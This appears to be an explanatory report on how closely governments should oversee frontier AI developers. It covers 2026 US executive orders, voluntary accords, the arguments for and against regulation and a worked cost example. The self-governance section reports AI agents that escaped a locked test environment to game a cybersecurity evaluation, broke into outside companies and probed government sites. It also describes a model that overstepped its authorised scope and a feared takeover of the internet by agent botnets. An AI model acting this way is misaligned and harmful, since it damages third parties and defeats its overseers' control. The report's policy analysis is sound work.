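# How hands-on governments should be toward a fast-growing AI industry

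## The range of government involvement and the forms it takes

Government involvement in artificial intelligence (AI) companies ranges from leaving them alone to owning them. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of the cases come from the United States because most frontier developers are American and the US government tried several kinds of oversight on them in 2026.

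Because the frontier of AI keeps moving, rules for frontier developers need a measure of which models count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 uses a test of a model's cyber capabilities instead. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but nobody knows how well a model hacks until someone tests it.

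The question has become pressing mainly because AI models have become more capable. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic at first gave roughly 50 organisations access to the model, and in June it announced that it would expand access to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that other developers will reach similar capabilities and that not all of them will restrict access in the same way.

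Large sums of money are also involved. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026 (the board reinstated him 11 days later), according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would add about $561 billion in federal tax revenue through 2035. That estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI, so it is better evidence of the industry's view of what regulation could cost than of the actual cost. In one exit poll after the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities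 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### From self-governance to state ownership

The possible kinds of involvement fall into a rough order, by how far the state's decision replaces the developer's own.

1. Self-governance: the developer sets its own limits, as when Anthropic itself judged Mythos too dangerous for public release, a decision that Cameron (2026) mentions in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.
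2. Voluntary commitments: the developer promises the government something that no law requires, as six technology companies did in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026.
3. Disclosure duties: the law makes the developer publish or report certain facts but leaves it free to release what it likes. A Utah proposal to make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, which Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, is of this kind.
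4. Audits: an outsider checks whether the developer's controls exist and work, and the law compels the developer to let the auditor in.
5. Licensing: the developer may not release a model until an agency approves it, which is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats new medicines.
6. Direct orders: an official tells a company to do something or to stop.
7. State ownership: the state holds all or part of the company and takes part in its decisions as an owner.

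Real schemes often fall between steps. The Accord includes audits, but the signatories agreed to them and no statute requires them. In 2026 the Trump administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, through which the companies would police one another, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. This would fall somewhere between voluntary commitments and legal duties, depending on whether a company could refuse to join.

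Voluntary steps can also become obligatory in practice over time. McDermott, another law firm, warned in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the June order's voluntary framework might evolve into a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company when someone sues it for negligence. A developer that never signed up could then lose a lawsuit for doing less than the signatories. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary critical of the June order, argues that the order is already a licensing requirement in practice, because no frontier developer that knows its own interest would stay out. That is a prediction about how officials will treat a company that refuses, and the order's text can neither confirm nor refute it.

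### Intervention, discretion and the branch that decides

People who argue about "hands-on" government often conflate how much the state intervenes, how much discretion its officials have, and which branch of government decides. Discretion here means an official's freedom to decide a case on its facts, where no rule fixes the result in advance. Officials can have almost no discretion or a great deal of it, whether the government intervenes heavily or lightly.

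Rules on selling advanced AI chips to China show how a strict regime can leave officials little discretion. Members of Congress have circulated a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Officials applying the ban would have little to decide beyond whether a given chip falls under it. Existing practice is looser, and its results depend far more on who is deciding, because the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, weighs buyers case by case. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Lau and colleagues, found that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them, including firms with ties to blacklisted companies.

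The June 2026 order, by contrast, is light and gives officials wide discretion. Developers choose whether to take part, and the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that the scheme does not authorize compulsory licensing. But the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark. Officials also help to select the "trusted partners" that get early access, and Mondaq found no criteria for that selection. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not specify what happens to a company that declines. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that such arrangements could "open the door to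 potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

Some of the secrecy may be justified, because developers could train their models to a published hacking test and attackers could learn from one. The policy writer Dean Ball guessed instead that the agencies were classifying the process to hide their inability to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations. Neither explanation accounts for the missing criteria for trusted partners, which the administration could publish without revealing anything about the test.

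Forms of involvement also differ in which branch of government decides. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would also ban remote access to the most advanced chips. A Chinese developer might notice little difference between the two, but Commerce can amend its own rule, whereas a statutory ban would stand until Congress changed it. A statute does not always fix the rules, however. The one behind the export licensing system gave Commerce the discretion that some members of Congress now want to take back.

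### The legal forms

In the United States, Congress makes the law, the president and the agencies carry it out, and the courts settle disputes about what it means and whether officials have followed it.

A statute, or law passed by a legislature, applies to everyone who meets its terms and lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. In Congress, both chambers must approve the same text, and then the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute. In the states, by contrast, CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Federal law can displace state law (preemption), and much of the debate in Congress has been about whether it should do so for AI.

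Agency regulations fill in details that statutes leave open. For example, a statute might require developers to report serious incidents but leave an agency to define "serious" and set the deadline. The agency can act only within the power the statute gives it. It usually publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and then adopts a final rule, a procedure known as notice and comment. The final rule binds companies much as a statute does. An interim rule takes effect before this procedure is complete, so the agency can act sooner, but affected companies have less chance to object first.

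An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. It does less to private companies than headlines tend to suggest. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that this order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties, and that only Congress can change the definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. The June order has similar limits. Agencies must carry it out within existing law and the funds Congress has appropriated, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it.

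A president can use executive orders to direct how agencies exercise the powers they already hold, including by setting which crimes prosecutors pursue first, what departments buy, and which grants carry conditions. Trump had no power to repeal state AI laws himself, for example, so his order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband funds. The law firm Lathrop GPM told its clients that the state laws would remain enforceable until the courts ruled or Congress acted.

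A company-specific order applies to a firm that an official names, and it too rests on an existing power. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes how Commerce used a private letter in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. On 23 November, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a public list of foreign firms to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. Such orders are fast because the official doesn't have to draft a general rule. Other companies learn little from them about what is allowed, and may learn nothing from a private letter.

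Judicial review is the power of the courts to check the actions of the other branches. A company harmed by a government decision can sue, and a judge will ask whether the official had the power to make it, followed the required procedure, gave adequate reasons and respected the Constitution. A judge who finds against the government can suspend the decision or set it aside. Anthropic, for example, sued after the US Department of Defense labelled it a supply chain risk.

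Judicial review works best when there is a government decision to challenge. A company that joins a voluntary scheme because it fears for its government contracts has no order to take to court. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order on related grounds, arguing that it rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass both ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts.

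### US policy since 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It covered safety and security, workers' rights, civil rights, bias and fraud, according to *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Blaze. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed an order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

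Federal policy was mostly deregulatory for the rest of 2025. The industry suffered a defeat on 1 July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But the White House published its AI Action Plan that month, promising to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and on 11 December Trump signed the order against state AI laws. The administration still intervened in some areas. In July Trump also directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet "unbiased AI principles". McDermott lists this directive among the deregulatory measures, although it used government purchasing to influence the models' output.

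In 2026 the government intervened more often, and in several legal forms.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | Company-specific order | Tom's Hardware |
| 20 March | White House proposes a national AI framework | Proposal to Congress | Broadband Breakfast |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on covered frontier models | Executive order | Federal Register |
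| June | Commerce restricts access to Claude Fable 5 | Company-specific order | Schneider |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Bill | Broadband Breakfast |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Arnold & Porter |
| 16 November | Commerce acts on rented access to restricted chips | Agency regulation (interim) | Lau and colleagues |
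| 23 November | Commerce adds seven companies to the Entity List | Company-specific order | Lau and colleagues |

Cameron saw the June order as a fundamental shift away from a hands-off approach. McDermott was more cautious, observing that the administration had added a security agenda while keeping its anti-regulation message. Events since then fit McDermott's reading better. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the September Accord as an apparent reversal of June's direction, towards what Trump called corporate "self-policing". Within three weeks, Jay Clayton, whom Trump had put in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". His task force is considering mandatory incident reporting for developers, according to MeriTalk's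 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

None of this produced a federal AI statute. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring expects them to push for legislation on frontier model safety after the new Congress convenes in January 2027, though Trump will still be able to veto it.

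## The case for closer oversight and the case for industry autonomy

Few people in the American debate defend either extreme. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a prominent critic of AI regulation. Yet he told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, should help oversee the safety of frontier models and that Congress could give it more authority and money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two sides disagree mostly about how far to trust developers' judgement and what officials would do with the power to overrule it.

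### Arguments for closer oversight

AI developers can harm people who never bought their models or agreed to the risk. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer much of the harm. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will take less care than if it also considered theirs, so the state has a reason to require more. Max Tegmark, a physicist who wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argued in a debate hosted by Shapira that sellers of medicines, cars and aircraft already have to convince independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. He wants the same burden of proof for superintelligence. (The comparison is a little loose, since American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards.) In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed a narrower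 approach in which the government could block or reverse a model's release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft, but only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the White House AI czar, thinks developers already have enough reason to be careful. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes a post in which he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers are already turning away from unpredictable models. Liability has the advantage that it delays no releases and leaves safety decisions with the people who know the product best.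 Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe chose this route in 2025 and that its strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

But a lawsuit works only if the victim can trace the harm to a particular product and the defendant can pay. Once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, further damage costs the company nothing, so liability gives companies the least incentive to prevent the largest harms. Amodei thinks neither liability nor regulation is enough alone and wants both. The AI commentator Zvi quotes this position and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

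Outsiders also struggle to tell how careful a developer is. The company holds the test results, training records and logs of failures, while customers, courts and legislators see little more than the finished model and whatever the company chooses to publish. A careful developer may therefore earn no more than a careless one with good publicity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", much as some banking supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would examine both the models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents.

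This is a better argument for disclosure and inspection than for a power to block releases, and even inspection can become mere paperwork. Zvi, who favours strong safety rules, writes that Anthropic has already produced one safety framework to satisfy California's transparency law, SB 53, alongside the policy it treats as the real one. He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions how independent private verification bodies would be, and any that rely on developers for their fees would have an obvious reason to go easy on them.

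Competition may make even cautious developers move too fast. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both spend three more months on safety. If only one waits, it loses customers and staff to the other. Neither can be sure the other will wait, so both rush. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI labs. On 28 July 2026, employees of those labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 signatures, along with endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories wanted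 the means to slow down if it became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Sacks's answer to the companies was "go ahead", since they set the pace. His point has force if, as Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, two American companies dominate progress at the frontier, because two companies can escape a prisoner's dilemma more easily than twenty. Sacks also thinks that giving up some raw power for reliability is now good business, which would leave little of the dilemma. However, competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He has some hope for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one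 another's safety practices because recruits and customers ask for them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Finally, some mistakes cannot be corrected after they cause harm. Societies have usually made technologies safer by learning from accidents, as when a carmaker recalls a faulty car, but nobody can recall an engineered virus or an AI model that thieves have copied. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this.

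The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on Overcoming Bias, that people mostly learn to control things by observing examples and trying to control them, so a ban on powerful AI would also stop the learning. He adds that regulation has worked best against concrete examples of things going wrong, and less well against vague, broad fears. This is a good objection to a ban but a weaker one to a slowdown, during which researchers could still study current models. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 for a similar reason. He writes that studying the alignment of early models felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks today's models are capable enough to make the extra time useful.

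### Arguments for industry autonomy

Officials often lack the knowledge to regulate well. According to an argument that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that knowledge is scattered among engineers, customers and competitors, and it changes before anyone can collect it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate even compared with earlier new technologies, and note that expert forecasts underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade. In the summer of 2026, after the government had restricted Anthropic's Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies, Dean Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration itself did not seem to know what standards a company would have to meet.

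Officials' lack of knowledge is a reason to leave decisions to developers only where developers know more, and on some questions they don't. Thierer argues that states should leave frontier models to federal officials because state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. Most company employees lack that access too. A government can also buy technical expertise, and Amodei would let it authorise private organisations to do the testing.

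Rules written early can stay in force after the facts behind them have changed. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), Thierer argues for a "learning period" without new AI rules. Hanson similarly argues that regulation suits stable technologies because it tends to block change. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, which would at least save legislators from rewriting the law whenever the models change.

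Legislators can amend a bad rule. Thierer mentions in his own testimony that Colorado's lawmakers voted to delay the state's AI law because of its costs and confusing provisions, but they did so before it took effect. Once companies have hired compliance staff and built their products around a rule, some will want to keep it, if only because newcomers would face the same expense.

This leads to the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Unlike a start-up, a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in sales. In 2023 *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* noted that a white paper calling for frontier regulation had many authors with connections to OpenAI and Google. By June 2026 the leading companies were writing proposals under their own names. OpenAI published a blueprint for a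 federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision. Anthropic promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative proposals. Sacks told both companies that if they kept asking for regulation without first slowing down themselves, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, so the text of a proposal is better evidence of its merits than the motive behind it. A proposal that exempts small developers is hard to describe as an attack on them. The proposal in Amodei's November essay would also leave companies exposed to lawsuits and tougher state laws, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for. But the exemption might not last. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen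 about tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million now would cost $1 million in two years, and a threshold fixed at that capability would soon cover small firms, though training costs may fall at a different rate. Legislators could avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier moves, but many more people could then run models that were previously considered dangerous.

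Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would help China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks said in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. This gives Sacks's argument some support, since it doesn't suggest that Beijing would slow down in return.

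Amodei replies that the United States can use part of its lead for safety and protect the rest, for instance through controls on chips. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the lead. Competition with China is also an argument for some kinds of oversight. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models (the numbers needed to run them). If so, American developers' progress also helps China, and a law requiring them to secure their weights would help the United States compete.

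The last argument for autonomy is that power over AI may be more dangerous in a government's hands than in a company's. An official who can block a model can favour friends and punish critics, and a government that controls the most capable models can use them against its own citizens. Amodei shares this fear. He calls powerful AI in the wrong hands potentially "the ultimate tool of autocracy", and he proposes a government power to block models but asks for safeguards against political favouritism in its use.

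But leaving companies alone doesn't disperse power either. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), Ball worried about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion. So this argument is strongest against oversight that depends on officials' discretion, and much weaker against narrow powers that a company can challenge in court.

### The Collingridge dilemma

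Several of these arguments are mainly about timing. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easy to steer only before its effects are known. Early on, few people depend on the technology and its makers can change it cheaply, but nobody knows which changes to ask for. By the time the harms are visible, businesses have built on the technology, investors have sunk money into it and users resist losing it.

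Both sides can appeal to the dilemma. Those who stress how hard it is to change course later will want rules now, while those who stress how little anyone knows at the start will want to wait. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argued for waiting in 2023, on the grounds that people would not truly understand the impacts of advanced AI until they had created it. The dilemma also applies to the rules themselves, because legislators can shape a new regulator most easily before they have seen how it behaves. Ball made a similar point when he told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the world people wanted to avoid.

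Intermediate measures can make the dilemma less severe. Amodei says Anthropic earlier supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because they would mainly produce evidence that legislators could use to write better-targeted rules later. But Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei expects AI to change beyond recognition in that time. If he is right, the period in which the risks are clear and the technology is still easy to steer may be shorter than the time it takes to legislate.

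His views have changed along with the models. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, in 2025 he backed transparency laws, and by June 2026 he wanted binding tests. In September he called for slower progress, and in November he also called for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The views of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed more. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, but after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, he said that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden".

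In December 2025 Ball opposed most AI regulation for the time being, arguing that democratic governments are "sort of meant to be reactive" and respond once the public has an impulse. By mid-2026 he had proposed independent audits of the labs, which readers debated in the comments under Hyperdimensional's *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*. This was a smaller change than it seems, because his 2025 paper with Ramakrishnan had already recommended regulating large developers. He also gained a stake in the outcome when he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). His argument about reactive government now supports regulation, because polls show public support for AI safety rules. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep such rules even if they slow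 development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who think it is advancing too slowly.

### A worked example of error costs

A reviewer can let a harmful model through or hold up a safe one, and whether a review is worth having depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a government review delays a new model, and the delay costs $1bn. If the model is harmful, it will do $40bn of damage, and the review would prevent half of that. On average, the review saves $20bn times the chance that the model is harmful, so it is worth the cost when that chance is above 5%.

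Now let the reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly block one safe model in ten, and each wrongful block costs the public $5bn in lost benefits. The chance that a model is safe is 1 − *p*, so wrongful blocks add (1 − *p*) × $0.5bn to the average cost. In billions of dollars, the review pays when

20*p* > 1 + 0.5(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 7.3%.

Irreversible harm, by contrast, strengthens the case for review. Suppose that one harmful model in ten does $1,000bn of damage instead of $40bn because nobody can undo it. The average damage from a harmful model rises to $136bn (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000), and half of that is $68bn. The review is then worth its cost when *p* is above 2.2%. At that level only about one model in 460 would do irreversible damage, so review can be worthwhile even if disaster is unlikely.

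The lower threshold depends on reviewers being able to catch irreversible harms. If they stop half of ordinary harms but no irreversible ones, because irreversible harms come from failures nobody thought to test for, the threshold goes back up to 8.1%. It rises about as far if reviewers catch half of all harms but wrongly block one in four safe models, at a cost of $20bn each.

| What the example assumes | The review pays if the chance of harm is above |
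|---|---|
| $1bn delay; review prevents half of a $40bn harm | 5% |
| Also: one safe model in ten blocked, at $5bn each | 7.3% |
| Also: one harmful model in ten does $1,000bn of damage | 2.2% |
| As in the row above, but the review misses all irreversible harm | 8.1% |
| Half of all harm prevented, but one safe model in four blocked, at $20bn each | 8.2% |

Many of the real disputes are about what to put into this sum. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that a developer has only a few months to earn money from a frontier model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. (The loss to society may be smaller than the developer's, because competitors gain some of what it loses, or larger if customers badly need the model.) Sacks, who called the fear of AI "a panic", presumably thinks the chance of harm is low. Amodei thinks the damage could be far above $40bn.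 If it were $200bn, with everything else as in the first row, the review would be worth its cost at a 1% chance of harm. Nobody can measure that chance for a model unlike any before it. But by this sum, an opponent of the imaginary review has to believe either that the chance of harm is below the threshold or that the reviewers would do their job badly.

### How self-governance fared in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data) and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents also reached Australia's Medicare portal without permission that year. Amodei writes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He adds that similar but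 less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Sceptics dispute what the attack reveals about AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition. This dispute matters less for judging self-governance, because OpenAI's controls failed and the failure harmed other companies, whether the cause was something in the agents or carelessness by the engineers. OpenAI was also slow to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

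OpenAI's response to the breach is the best evidence for autonomy. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause model training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after agents had probed US government sites. The same month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A reader commenting on Ball's proposal suggested that auditors should look for what a lab "declined at cost", because a lab can meet its own standards by writing lax ones. OpenAI does better on that test than its critics might have expected, because it gave up training time and then a planned release when no federal statute required either.

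Two things weaken this evidence. The training pauses came after agents had already reached outside systems, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Congress, the White House and the press were also watching closely, so the companies' restraint in 2026 is a poor guide to how they would behave without the threat of regulation.

Anthropic's record supports the argument about competitive pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He may well be sincere, but Anthropic would be judging its own safety, and it had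 already rewritten a more formal promise when keeping it might have meant falling behind.

The Hugging Face attack also complicates the case for licensing. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a rule that only required government approval before release would not have stopped it. Inspectors inside the company, or an agency with authority over testing and training, might have noticed the weak controls, but either would involve the state much earlier in a developer's work than a check on finished models would.

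## Voluntary agreements and government testing before release

In 2026 the US government tried, without a new law, to find out what frontier models could do before their public release. Developers can legally decline the testing scheme in the order of 2 June or stay out of the White House Accord, so a lot depends on why companies would agree to requests they dislike.

### The June order, step by step

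Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending computer networks. Section 3, which deals with frontier developers, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme described below.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models hack.
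2. The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and two White House advisers.
3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
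5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model next.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Nothing limits how long those partners can have the model before its public release, so the public might get it well over a month after the government does. A review could also be much shorter, since 30 days is a maximum.

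Trusted partners get early access so that defenders have a head start. If a new model can find unknown flaws, a bank or power company that gets it early can fix its systems before criminals have an equally good tool. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better defensive tools. Many of these have few technical staff, so they may need help installing patches more than early access to a model.

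The order doesn't specify which test result should delay a release or who would ask for the delay. Because the benchmark tests only hacking, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen.

Section 3 ends with the clause disclaiming any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore kept its full power over exports and used it ten days later to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5.

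### The draft Trump declined to sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, and the White House had invited technology executives to the ceremony, but he called it off that day.

Like the June order, the May draft was voluntary and ruled out licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI". Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. People still often describe the draft as much tougher than the order. For example, BOL News' *OpenAI to submit future ChatGPT models for US government review* reported that the draft would have required companies to submit their models.

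The main difference was how long the government would have access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, gives the draft's limit as 90 days and notes that some industry officials wanted 14. (SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least 90 days", which would make 90 days a minimum instead of a maximum.) If Dean Ball is right that a developer has only a few months to earn money from a frontier model, a 90-day review could use up most of that time. In the one other notable change BGR found, the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

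Accounts differ on why Trump cancelled the signing. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) linked the decision to concern that the order would shrink the American lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE summarised. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

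All of these could be true at once. The change from 90 days to 30 is some evidence that the objections mattered, because a scheduling problem would not have required a new text.

### What became of the August framework

The order left the details to a framework that officials would design with developers. On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day the White House briefed a group of companies on it. The White House did not publish the framework.

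Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people at or near the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would review the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for the company's own employees.

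The limit on employees' access could matter more than it seems because it covers internal deployment, in which a company uses a model it hasn't released. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that many earlier proposals ignored this use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model. But the limit would apply for 30 days at most. Officials also asked companies for models as close to launch as possible, so a developer could have used a model internally for months before submitting it. Testing late measures something close to what customers will get but leaves little time to fix any problems.

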